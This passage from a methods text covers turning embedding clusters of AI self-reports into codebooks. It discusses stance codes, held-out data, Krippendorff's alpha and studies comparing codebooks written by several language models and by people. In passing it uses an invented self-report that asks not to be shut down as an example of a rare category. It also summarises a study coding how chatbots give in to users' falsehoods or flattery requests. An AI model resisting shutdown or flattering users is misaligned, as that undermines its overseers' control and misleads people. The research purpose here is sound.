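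The table is hard to interpret when model and stance are correlated. In the example of A and B, clustering by model and clustering by stance agree on 180 of the 200 answers. The adjusted Rand index between them is 0.64, which many analysts would take for a fairly good match. Only the other 20 answers can show whether the clusters follow model or stance, so reading them is more useful than any summary statistic. If the ten claims from A are in the same cluster as the claims from B, the clusters follow stance (or the wording that goes with it). If they are with A's denials, the clusters follow the model.

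Another check is to have a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, keeping each claim, denial and hedge, and then cluster the rewritten answers. A cluster that disappears probably reflected style. One that remains may or may not reflect content, because the classifier in the study by Sun and colleagues could still recognise the models after rewriting. Part of what it recognised may have been content, since models also differ in what they say. As with extraction before clustering, the rewriter may impose its own vocabulary, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals, especially the hedges.

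Leaving out one model at a time shows which categories depend on a single model. With seven models, the researcher repeats the clustering seven times, each time without one of them, and uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the grouping of the remaining answers with the original one. This takes little computation because the embeddings can be reused. If the category "pull towards the next word" disappears without one model, it may be a real habit of that model, but it shouldn't be reported as a general category of AI self-report. Models from the same family should probably be left out together, because a category may persist in a similar model after its main source is removed. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier could identify the right one of four Qwen models of different sizes only 59.8% of the time.

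None of this helps with denials, which need a separate label for stance. *ArguAgent* (2026), a system for grouping students by their opinions, had the same problem. Its developers first tried to cluster 200 student answers with a small OpenAI embedding model, but "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" were too similar to separate. They then had a language model extract each student's claim and sorted the claims into three positions by their wording. This handled opposites more reliably, although only one person coded the answers for comparison.

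The label can also come after the clustering. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026), which analyses company reviews, includes a prompt that has a language model check whether a topic's documents convey opposing stances, such as "present vs. absent" or "strong vs. weak". If they do, the model splits the topic, gives example documents for each part and explains why the parts conflict. The prompt allows a split only when the conflict is clear. With self-reports, this restriction might leave many hedged answers in the same topic as outright claims, so the researcher would need to add "leaves open" as a separate stance.

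Labelling first lets the researcher cluster the claims, denials and undecided answers separately, so the embedding model can't confuse a denial with a claim. A person should also label a few hundred answers, to measure how often the language model gets the stance wrong. But the split makes the groups smaller. Model B's ten denials would hardly form a cluster under the Dreamachine team's settings, let alone reveal several kinds of denial. Studying how a model denies experience when it usually claims it therefore requires many more answers from that model.

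## Turning clusters into a codebook

Clusters don't come with definitions. Software can assign a new answer to a cluster, for example by finding the nearest k-means centre, but that centre is a list of hundreds of numbers that readers can't interpret, so they have no stated criteria for checking whether the answer belongs there. Researchers therefore turn clusters into a codebook, a written set of categories (codes) with definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and examples.

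Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, describe a codebook as a function, g, that takes a text and returns a category or a number. They argue that any systematic analysis of texts contains such a function, even if the researchers never discuss it. The 2018 preprint lists four useful properties of g: people can interpret it, it bears on a question of theoretical interest, coders or computers can apply it with the resources available, and its labels have high fidelity, meaning that a reader who goes from a label to the texts is not surprised.

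Labels that are more interesting theoretically often fit the texts less well. For example, "language models express curiosity" is a more interesting label than "answers that mention curiosity", but it may be less accurate.

This section uses an invented study as its example. Researchers ask five models the same open question about their current state and collect 4,000 answers. They set 2,000 aside unread, cluster 1,600 of the rest and keep the last 400 for trying out the codebook. One cluster contains 200 answers that mention curiosity.

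### Reading the centre, the edge and the outliers

*Computational Grounded Theory* (Nelson, 2020) makes returning from the clusters to the texts a fixed step in the analysis. Grounded theory is an older sociological method in which researchers derive categories from their material by reading and comparing it. In Nelson's version, software detects patterns. The researcher then reads texts that represent each pattern, revises the interpretation, and tests it with further computation.

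Nelson applied the method to about a million words by four women's organisations, two from Chicago and two from New York. The keywords suggested that the Chicago groups wrote in concrete terms and the New York groups in abstract ones, a pattern Nelson had not noticed when reading sentence by sentence. She then read the ten texts with the highest weight for each of the 12 main topics. Her reading showed how the abstract words formed political arguments, and revealed that the New York groups wrote more about individuals and the Chicago groups more about institutions.

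Ten top texts can be a narrow sample, however. Nelson lists them for the topic on the history of the movement, and judging by the file names, all ten are pieces of one 1973 article, "The Power of History". With self-reports, the ten most central answers could easily be near-copies from one model, so it is safer to limit how many come from each model.

In the invented study, the researchers read the 20 answers nearest the centre of the curiosity cluster, four from each model, and 19 claim curiosity. Of the 20 answers at the edge, 12 deny being curious and five leave the matter open, so the name "expresses curiosity", which the central answers suggest, would not fit the whole cluster. Since neither sample shows how common each kind of answer is, the researchers also read the other 160. In total, 120 answers affirm curiosity, 50 deny it and 30 are undecided.

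They also read 50 of HDBSCAN's outliers. Nelson mentions that researchers can deliberately pick outliers to find counterexamples. One outlier, "I keep wanting to know how the story ends", fits the theme without using the word, so the definition will have to refer to wanting to find something out.

### Rejecting, merging and splitting

Some clusters should not become codes. Suppose 70 answers share the opening "What a fascinating question to sit with", 66 of them come from one model, and they have nothing else in common. The checks for style and source described earlier would reveal this. The researchers reject the cluster as a category but keep its answers, which may still receive other codes. The curiosity cluster passes these checks because all five models contribute to it and its answers share a subject.

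*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check for categories proposed by a language model. In their example, GPT-4 suggested codes for interviews with software engineers and grouped them into themes. The researchers then merged redundant codes, discarded oversimplified ones and checked whether each theme captured shared meaning or only surface similarity.

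The remaining clusters may be too broad or too narrow. Nelson compared topic models with 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics. In the model with 20, one topic combined car maintenance with sexually transmitted infections. In the model with 50, three topics covered different classes offered by the same organisation, Hull House in Chicago. Nelson wanted more general topics and chose 40, but a historian of adult education might have preferred 50.

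To decide whether to merge two clusters, researchers can try to write a rule that separates them. Suppose a cluster near the curiosity cluster contains 45 answers about wanting the conversation to continue. Wanting to find something out differs from wanting a conversation not to end, and two people could apply that distinction, so the clusters become separate codes. If nobody could write such a rule, the researchers would merge them. An answer that expresses both wishes can receive both codes, although most clustering methods would not put it in two clusters.

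### Theme and stance

The curiosity cluster still needs to be split, but not into three unrelated categories. If the researchers report all 200 answers under a single code, "curiosity", many readers will think that all 200 claim curiosity. Only 120 (60%) do. The label would surprise a reader in the other 80 cases, so its fidelity is poor.

The single code also hides differences between models. If one model gives 35 affirmations and five denials, and another gives the reverse, both have 40 answers about curiosity under the code.

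The researchers therefore give each answer one code for its theme and another for its stance.

| Stance on curiosity | Example | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms | "I feel curious about new ideas." | 120 | 60% |
| Denies | "A new question does not make me curious." | 50 | 25% |
| Leaves open | "I feel curious, but perhaps I only process text." | 30 | 15% |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) used such a scheme in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* to analyse what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how an AI system should behave. For each value on their list, they coded a positive mention as 1, a request for the opposite as −1, and a mixed or unclear mention as 0. This showed that people disagree about some subjects, such as how human-like a model should seem. Counting mentions would have shown only that the subject comes up often.

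Their code 0 combines divided answers with answers that the coder can't interpret. Self-reports should have separate codes for these, because a deliberately open answer about the model's state is a finding, while an unclear answer is missing data.

Separate stance codes also make the codebook easy to extend. If the researchers add the theme "boredom", they can reuse the same three stances. If each combination of theme and stance were its own category, ten themes would need 30 separate definitions.

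### Writing the entries

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) requires every code to have a label, a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example, so that another coder can inspect and apply it. The entry for the theme might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Curiosity |
| Definition | The answer addresses whether the model itself wants to find something out. |
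| Include | Claims, denials and doubts, with or without the word "curious" |
| Exclude | Curiosity of users or of people in general; "curious" meaning "odd" |
| Example | "I keep wanting to know how the story ends." |

The stance codes need rules too, especially for hedges. The researchers count "something like curiosity" as affirming, and a claim followed by a doubt about it as leaving the matter open. Both decisions are debatable, and writing them down as rules lets readers see them and disagree.

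Tamme and colleagues also add a residual code for relevant content that fits no other code, and allow no other catch-all categories. Coders tend to force unusual answers into the nearest category when there is no residual code, and several such codes would give them too many places to put difficult cases. An answer without relevant content, such as "Please paste the file again", gets no code. But they acknowledge that a missing code can also mean that the language model doing the coding failed to return a result. An explicit code for "makes no statement about its own states" would distinguish these answers from failed coding.

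### Trying the codebook on fresh texts

The researchers who wrote the rules know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether the rules are clear. In the invented study, two people who did not write the codebook independently code the 400 reserved answers. Both assign the curiosity theme to 52 answers, and they disagree about 12 others. Nine of the 12 contain the phrase "I'm curious what you think", which is a polite way of asking the user a question. The researchers add a rule that excludes an answer with this phrase from the theme unless the answer also discusses the model's own curiosity.

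They wrote the new rule to fit the 400 answers, so they can't test it properly on those. Instead they collect 300 new answers from the same models and have two people code them. This may take several rounds, and some disagreement usually remains. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person independently code 10% of their texts, the two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. They attribute the disagreement to how subjective it is to judge values. Statements about inner states are probably no easier to judge, so anyone who reports the share of affirmations should also report the agreement between coders.

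### The split-sample rule

The 2,000 answers set aside at the start are the invented study's held-out data. Egami and colleagues recommend randomly dividing the texts into two parts before any other step, including preprocessing. Researchers can cluster, read and revise as often as they like on one part. They then freeze the codebook and use the other part once, to estimate how common each category is or how much that differs between conditions.

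The default is to use half the texts for discovery and half for estimation. Egami and colleagues used only 10% of 113,424 consumer complaints to a US agency for discovery, because that was already more than 11,000 texts and leaving more for estimation makes the estimates more precise.

Following the rule can mean running a new experiment. In one of their experiments, people explained what the government should do about a man who had entered the United States illegally. The team named the topics from the discovery half, trying to fit them into three expected groups: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they applied the topics to the held-out half, they realised that some labels were wrong and that the answers suggested further categories. Changing the labels then would have removed the benefit of the split, so they ran a new experiment with 1,094 people. This time two members of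 the team labelled the topics independently before anyone opened the held-out half.

Estimating on the discovery data misleads for two reasons. One is that the categories depend on which answers are in the sample. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with four people. Two will write about a candidate's morals if they receive a certain message and about taxes if they don't. The other two will write about polarisation with the message and immigration without it. The researcher gives the message to two people chosen at random, which can happen in six ways. In four of these, the answers cover all four topics, but in the other two they cover only two. A researcher who takes the categories from the answers would therefore measure different things depending on who received the message. The average error of an estimate for "taxes" isn't defined if some of the possible assignments produce no such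 category. Fixing the codebook beforehand removes the problem.

The other reason is overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. Suppose half the answers in the invented study followed a neutral prompt and half a prompt that denies any inner life, and suppose the prompts made no difference at all. If the researchers compare the prompts on 20 independent categories at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

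1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If researchers choose the most striking category and test only that one on held-out answers, the chance of a false result is 5%. Searching through different sets of clusters makes false results more likely, because each set adds new comparisons. Egami and colleagues add that people can easily justify a grouping after the fact, even if it came from randomness, so a plausible label gives little protection against false results.

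Nelson's last step, pattern confirmation, does not meet this standard. She tested her patterns with new tools, including a program that finds names. Of the names of people and organisations it found, 61% were names of people in the New York texts, compared with 38% in the Chicago texts. This is good evidence that she read the texts correctly. But she ran the tests on the same texts that suggested the patterns, so they cannot show that the patterns hold in other writings by these groups.

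In the invented study, coders apply the frozen codebook to the 2,000 held-out answers, with this result for curiosity.

| Stance on curiosity | Discovery cluster | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms | 120 (60%) | 162 (54%) |
| Denies | 50 (25%) | 87 (29%) |
| Leaves open | 30 (15%) | 51 (17%) |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

Denials make up a larger share of the held-out answers partly because the written definition covers denials that the software had grouped with stock disclaimers about processing text. The 60% figure was accurate for the cluster, which was not a representative sample of the models' answers about curiosity.

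Random splits are a bigger problem with language models than with people. They can put identical sentences, or answers from one conversation, into both parts, so the held-out data are not really new. Researchers should keep each conversation entirely in one part and remove exact repeats from the discovery part only, since repetition affects how common a category is. If the models are still available, researchers can use all existing answers for discovery and collect new ones after freezing the codebook. This avoids most of the loss of texts at each step that Egami and colleagues worry about.

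### When to stop, and what to do with rare categories

A codebook has no natural stopping point, because adding codes always describes the texts in more detail. Tamme and colleagues point out that simple measures are misleading. A codebook scores higher on the number of codes if it splits categories into fragments, and higher on the share of texts that receive a code if its categories are broad. For example, the single code "says something about itself" would cover nearly every self-report.

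*Integrating Human and Machine Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes an older rule from grounded theory, by which researchers choose new material based on their interim results and keep comparing it with the old until they reach theoretical saturation, the point at which more material no longer changes the categories. With self-reports, researchers can check for saturation by reading the reports assigned to the residual code.

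In the invented study, 36 of the 400 trial answers get the residual code. Nine of them state a preference for one kind of task, so the researchers add a code for task preferences. The other 27 have nothing obvious in common. The next 300 answers contain no new kind of statement, so the researchers stop. If a kind of statement appears in 1% of all answers, the chance that 300 random answers contain none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a kind they missed is probably rarer than 1%. This applies only to these five models and this question, because a sixth model could produce new kinds of statement.

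Leaving the decision to a language model seems risky at present. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tried letting one read the answers in sequence and maintain its own codebook. The codes were useful at first, but as the model read more answers they became too broad or redundant, and the model rarely corrected them. The researchers then adapted an existing list of values and added two codes after one of them had read all 1,500 answers and coded 400 freely.

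A category can be rare and still important. If one answer in 2,000 contains a request not to be shut down, a clustering method with a minimum cluster size of ten will not find it, but someone reading the outliers might. The researchers can give it a code if they can define it clearly, but they should report the number of answers instead of a percentage. At a rate of one in 2,000, there is about a 37% chance that the 2,000 held-out answers contain no example, so its absence there would prove little. To study such a category, they need to collect more answers in situations likely to produce it. Rare categories that do not matter to the research question can stay under the residual code.

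### The objection that analysts make the codes

Some researchers reject coding altogether. Nelson discusses the sociologist Richard Biernacki, who argues that coding obscures what the analyst is trying to explain and proposes interpreting each text as a whole instead. *Computational grounded theory revisited* criticizes Nelson's approach more narrowly, arguing that it wrongly assumes that software returns natural clusters of meaning, that researchers can understand texts with limited immersion, and that indirect validation is enough.

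The criticism about natural clusters is not quite fair to Nelson, who writes that there is no objective way to choose the best model for a set of texts. The criticism about limited immersion is stronger, because ten top texts can all come from one article. It is also the easiest to address for self-reports, since most are short and a researcher can read several hundred in a few days.

Egami and colleagues accept the central point of the objection. They write that there is no single correct g, that two teams might notice different things in the same data, and that any codebook is "only one possible interpretation". But they argue that the analyst's choice of categories does not determine the results. For example, once researchers have fixed a definition of "affirming curiosity", they can't choose how many held-out answers fit it.

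The definition still matters a great deal. Suppose 33 of the 162 held-out affirmations use wording such as "something like curiosity". The codebook counts these as affirmations, so 54% of the answers affirm curiosity. If it counted them as leaving the matter open, the share would be 43%. Neither figure is wrong, so the researchers could write both rules before opening the held-out data and report both results.

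Egami and colleagues are more optimistic about such differences. They expect that two teams who measured employment in different ways would probably reach similar findings, because both would be looking at the same facts. Their own complaints study is a counterexample. The software found eight features in the discovery texts in the 2018 version and five in the 2022 version. Both lists include a feature labelled as detailed complaints, with "letter" and "request" among its keywords, but this feature made a prompt response from the company more likely in the 2018 version and less likely in the 2022 version.

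Both versions used the same number of complaints and kept 90% of them for estimation, so the split-sample rule did not prevent the reversal. The most likely explanation is that the analysis estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, and the others had changed. For example, the earlier list included debt collection and the later one did not. Held-out data guard against chance patterns, but only a second codebook, preferably by another writer, can show whether a result depends on how someone divided up the texts.

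## Eight models write codebooks for the same interviews

The reversed effect in the complaints study was discovered only because Egami's team had published two different lists of features. Tamme and colleagues made this kind of comparison on purpose. They had eight language models write codebooks for the same interviews and then code the interviews with those codebooks. The models came from five companies, and four of the eight were Anthropic's.

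An AI interviewer questioned human respondents at one organisation about subjects such as AI training, teamwork and employee engagement. After cleaning, 668 interviews remained, sorted into six themes. The team removed the interviewer's questions and divided the answers into 13,166 units, almost all of them 80 words or shorter. Every model worked with the same units, so differences between their results could not come from how the text was divided.

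### Own codebooks and a shared one

For each theme, every model read the same 15 randomly chosen interviews and wrote a codebook of at most six categories, with up to five codes in each. Eight models and six themes gave 48 codebooks. Every model then coded all the units under two conditions, first with its own codebook and then with the one Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the theme. The team had chosen Opus before any codebook was written. A model could give a unit several codes or none. Each model coded the whole corpus three times in each condition. The two conditions are the same for Opus, so there were 15 combinations of model and codebook per theme, and 6 × 3 × 15 = 270 coding runs.

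When a model uses its own codebook, the result reflects both the categories it chose and how it applies them. With the shared codebook, all eight models choose from one list, so any disagreement comes from how they apply it. Having every model use every codebook would have taken 1,152 runs. The design used here needed fewer, but all its figures for agreement between models depend on one model's codebooks.

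### Krippendorff's alpha

Tamme and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure in the analysis of texts:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between coders on the same texts, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were spread over the texts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Unlike the usual form of kappa, alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels.

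Suppose two people code the stance of the six invented reports from the first section. Both code A and B as affirming a feeling, C and D as denying one, and F as making no statement. They disagree only about E, a claim of curiosity followed by doubt about it, which the first person codes as affirming and the second as leaving the matter open. The observed disagreement is 1/6, or 0.167. Of the 12 labels, five are for affirming, four for denying, two for no statement and one for leaving the matter open. Two labels drawn from them at random differ with a probability of 0.742, so alpha is 1 − 0.167 / 0.742 ≈ 0.78.

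If coders can give several codes to one text, some disagreements are worse than others. Tamme and colleagues used a distance called MASI:

distance = 1 − J × m

J is the number of codes that both coders assigned, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. The factor m is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they partly overlap and 0 if they share no codes. If one coder gives an answer the code "curiosity" and another gives it "curiosity" and "task preference", J is 1/2 and the distance is 2/3. The extra code here counts as two thirds of a complete disagreement, which is a heavy penalty when some models assign codes more freely than others.

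Disagreements also lower alpha more when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each assign a code to five answers out of 100 and agree on three of them. They differ on only four answers, so they agree on 96%, but alpha is 0.58. If each had assigned the code to 50 answers and they had differed on four, alpha would be 0.92. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found this effect when they coded texts from 14 political science studies for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the three coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. A low alpha for a rare kind of self-report, such as a request not to be shut down, may therefore be a weaker sign of disagreement than it seems.

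### How much the models agreed

The table gives the average over the six themes. The last two columns show the agreement among three runs of the same model.

| Model | Codes per codebook | Units with a code (own codebook) | Alpha, own codebook | Alpha, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.804 | 0.819 |
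| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.831 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Codebooks averaged from 15 to 25 codes, depending on the model, even though all the models had the same interviews and the same instruction to use as few codes as possible. DeepSeek wrote the longest codebooks but found a code for a smaller share of the units than Opus or Sonnet did, so longer codebooks did not always cover more of the material.

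When a model used its own codebook, its runs agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.92. On the shared codebook, runs of one model agreed at 0.84 on average, while different models agreed at only about 0.69, ranging from 0.66 to 0.72 across themes. This means two runs of the same model had about 16% of the disagreement that chance would produce, while two different models had about 31%. Krippendorff's usual guideline is to rely on values above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Agreement between different models was just below 0.67 on two of the six themes.

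A researcher who checks a coding by running one model three times would miss half of this disagreement. The runs look consistent because the model interprets the codebook the same way each time, even when that interpretation is wrong.

Models did not apply their own categories more consistently than Opus's. Five of the seven other models agreed with themselves slightly more when they used Opus's codebook. The four Anthropic models agreed with each other a little more (0.71) than the four from other companies (0.68), but the shared codebook came from an Anthropic model, which may explain the gap.

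Some of the differences between models may come from their settings. In a small test on 60 units, Gemini's agreement between runs rose from 0.760 to 0.815 when the team reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. That change is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the table.

### Which distinctions a codebook keeps

The alphas give little information about the categories. Tamme and colleagues illustrate how the models' categories differ with the workload codes in the theme on team check-ins. Opus wrote five codes: working hours, stress or energy, workload drivers, protected time and recovery, and whether the workload is sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 wrote three: workload intensity and sustainability, task prioritisation and allocation, and fragmentation and task switching.

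The statements in the next table are invented, and the codes are the ones that seem to fit best, judging by their names.

| Statement | Opus 4.8's code | GPT-4.1's code |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm online until nine most evenings." | working hours | intensity and sustainability |
| "By Thursday I'm exhausted." | stress or energy | intensity and sustainability |
| "Nobody tells us which task comes first." | workload drivers | prioritisation and allocation |
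| "I jump between five projects a day." | workload drivers | fragmentation and task switching |

With Opus's codebook, an analyst could report how many people complain about long hours and how many about exhaustion, but could not separate unclear priorities from constant switching. With GPT-4.1's codebook, the analyst could make the second distinction but not the first. The usual advice to start with many codes and merge them later doesn't solve this, because the shorter list contains a distinction that the longer one lacks. Coders could apply either codebook with high consistency, and alpha would not show what the codebook had left out.

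The models also had to declare whether each code has ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, or is a plain category, and they disagreed. In the theme on employee engagement, Haiku gave ordered levels to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. An analyst who accepted these labels could calculate an average satisfaction level with Haiku's codebook but only count mentions with DeepSeek's.

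### What the audit did not compare

No person coded the interviews, so the study can't show which codebook is best or whether any is good. Tamme and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as a test of how much results depend on the model.

Each model also wrote only one codebook per theme. GPT-4.1's short codebooks are probably a real tendency, since the average covers six of them. But the difference in the workload codes could be chance, and a second attempt by Opus might have included task switching. Asking every model for three codebooks per theme would show how much codebooks vary between models and how much between attempts by the same model.

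The team compared the codebooks by their length, their scales and the share of units they covered, but did not measure whether they divide the units in similar ways. The adjusted Rand index can measure this even when the codes differ, unlike alpha, because it depends only on which texts are grouped together. The coding runs with the models' own codebooks already contain the necessary data, so adding this measurement would take little extra work.

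### Comparisons with human coders

Three studies from 2026 compared models with people on similar material. In their study of what people want from AI, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a language model apply the same list of values as the human coders. On the sample that two people coded, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. Over all 1,500 answers, kappa between human and model was 0.51.

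The model's result does not show that it coded better than the second person. The main coder had seen the model's codes before coding the full set, and noticed that this had made her more alert to one category, obedience. The model also assigned codes more liberally, so its counts were consistently higher, although nine of its ten most frequent values were also in the human top ten. The human coders disagreed because each had a stable but different understanding of a few codes, such as "customisation", which a discussion might have fixed. A model's liberal coding would need a stricter rule in the codebook rather than discussion, and even that might only reduce it.

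That study gave the model a finished list. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and five people developed their own codes for 903 answers from a survey of doctoral students, then grouped these codes into themes. The adjusted Rand index between human and model groupings averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. Agreement varied widely across the six survey questions. For codes, the index was 0.35 on how to improve students' finances and 0.85 on whether students had anything else to add. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest agreement.

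Bergmann and colleagues regard 0.61 as close to the human coders' consistency of 0.68. But they calculated the 0.68 by comparing each coder's codes with that same coder's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study does not measure how well two people would have agreed. The coders also looked at GPT-5.4's results and said that these reflected their own categories, but people reviewing a sensible list can easily overlook what is missing from it.

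Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*. They analysed interviews with 31 disabled students who had talked to a robot and a voice assistant about support at university. A researcher with expertise in disability and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each developed five themes. The adjusted mutual information between the two groupings was 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes.

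Both values were well above a random baseline made by shuffling Claude's labels 100,000 times. This shows only that Claude did not group the statements at random. Its grouping could still differ from the human one in most respects.

Some of the difference came from what the themes were about. The human theme "power dynamics" was split fairly evenly among three of Claude's themes, and none of Claude's five theme names refers to power or control. Neither way of dividing the material is wrong, but only the human one shows how often students talked about being in control.

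One case in this study is more worrying than the averages. A student feared that robots might have hidden biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as a concern about ableism and other biases, but Claude's code mentioned bias and discrimination but not ableism. When Markelius and colleagues compared the researcher's codes with Claude's using an embedding model, this pair still had the highest similarity of all (0.639). In a study of self-reports, "something that functions like resistance" could similarly become "negative emotion", and an embedding-based check would probably miss the change.

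### Unclear rules divide people and models alike

People disagree about labels too, so a model that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with 13 language models on the same 14 tasks. In the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the human coders. In the other seven, the human average fell to 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that the human coders disagreed on.

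The three researchers did the human coding themselves and deliberately did not train together. A practised team would probably have agreed more, so "as good as people" here means as good as careful people working only from the written rules.

For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. Two small older models got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer rules. The alpha of 0.69 between models on the interviews may therefore partly reflect how clearly Opus wrote its codebooks.

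Similar codes often cause trouble. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) describes a 67-item codebook that researchers developed with a model's help. Human coders later found gaps in it, and they disagreed mostly about the boundaries between codes with similar meanings.

### A codebook for texts that models wrote

The closest case to AI self-reports is a study of how chatbots behave when a user pushes them. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent 60 models the same scripted conversations, in which a user insists on a falsehood, asks for a fake doctor's note or wants praise for a bad plan. He read 40 of the transcripts, wrote a codebook with 17 codes for how a model resists or gives in, and had six language models apply it. On 50 transcripts, three human coders agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.46, and the six models agreed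 with each other at 0.66.

Parikh also had two model runs write codebooks from the same 40 transcripts without seeing his. One, which had no description of the study, found 15 of his 17 categories. The other, which had a one-sentence description, found all 17, but it proposed 34 categories, which makes matches easier. In an earlier test, cited in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), only 31% of the codes that GPT-4 produced from medical education transcripts matched human codes, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable. Newer models are probably better at this, though short scripted conversations are also easier to categorise than free discussion.

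The models found categories more easily than they judged them. Parikh gave three other models the codebook and asked which codes two readers would apply the same way. Their ranking correlated only weakly with the agreement he had measured (0.28, not significant). This test is hard because the human coders' own patterns of agreement differed a good deal.

One of Parikh's codes covers replies in which a model refuses by referring to its own rules or to being an AI. It is the closest code in his codebook to a self-report, and it was among the hardest to apply. After Parikh settled the disputed cases, agreement between the models and the human reference had a kappa of 0.54 for this code, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for the other codes behind his main findings.

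He found that Google's models refused this way most often. Two of the six coders were also Google models, so he recalculated the result without them, and the difference between companies remained. The Google coders therefore did not create the pattern in this study. This test covers applying a codebook, not writing one.

### What this implies for self-reports

None of these studies had several models write codebooks for AI self-reports, so this paragraph is inference. The "kinds of experience" listed for a model will probably depend on who wrote the list. If eight models wrote codebooks for the 4,000 invented answers from the previous section, one codebook might have separate codes for curiosity, interest and absorption, while another might have one code for engagement and one for wanting to continue. The number of categories would then depend as much on the codebook's writer as on the answers.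 The model writing the codebook may also share training influences with the model it describes, which could lead both to use some of the same categories by default.

I expect the codebooks to differ most in how they handle stance. A model that tends to use ordered levels, as Haiku did, might treat a denial as the lowest level of curiosity. A model that tends to use plain categories, as DeepSeek did, might write a code for denials or put "I am not curious" under curiosity. Researchers should therefore decide how to record stance themselves, before any model writes a codebook, and leave only the themes to the models.

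They can then have several models and at least one person write codebooks from the same answers, more than once each, and compare how the codebooks group the answers. Cost is no obstacle, since coding 4,000 units once would cost between about $2 and $36 at the prices Tamme and colleagues paid, depending on the model. Reading the answers on which the codebooks disagree takes longer, but those answers show which distinctions someone has to choose.

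Agreement between models is a less reliable sign that they coded an answer correctly. If all of them code "something like curiosity" as plain curiosity, no disagreement will reveal the mistake, so a person should also read a random sample of the answers that every model coded alike.

For answers that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower end counts none of the ambiguous answers as having the property, and the upper end counts all of them. In the invented study, 162 of the 300 held-out answers affirm curiosity, 33 of them only with a hedge. If coders also split over 20 of the 51 answers that leave the matter open, the share of affirmations is between 129/300 and 182/300, or 43% to 61%. A five-point difference between two chatbots would mean little against a range that wide, unless the same rule for hedges had been applied to both and the result also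 held under the opposite rule.
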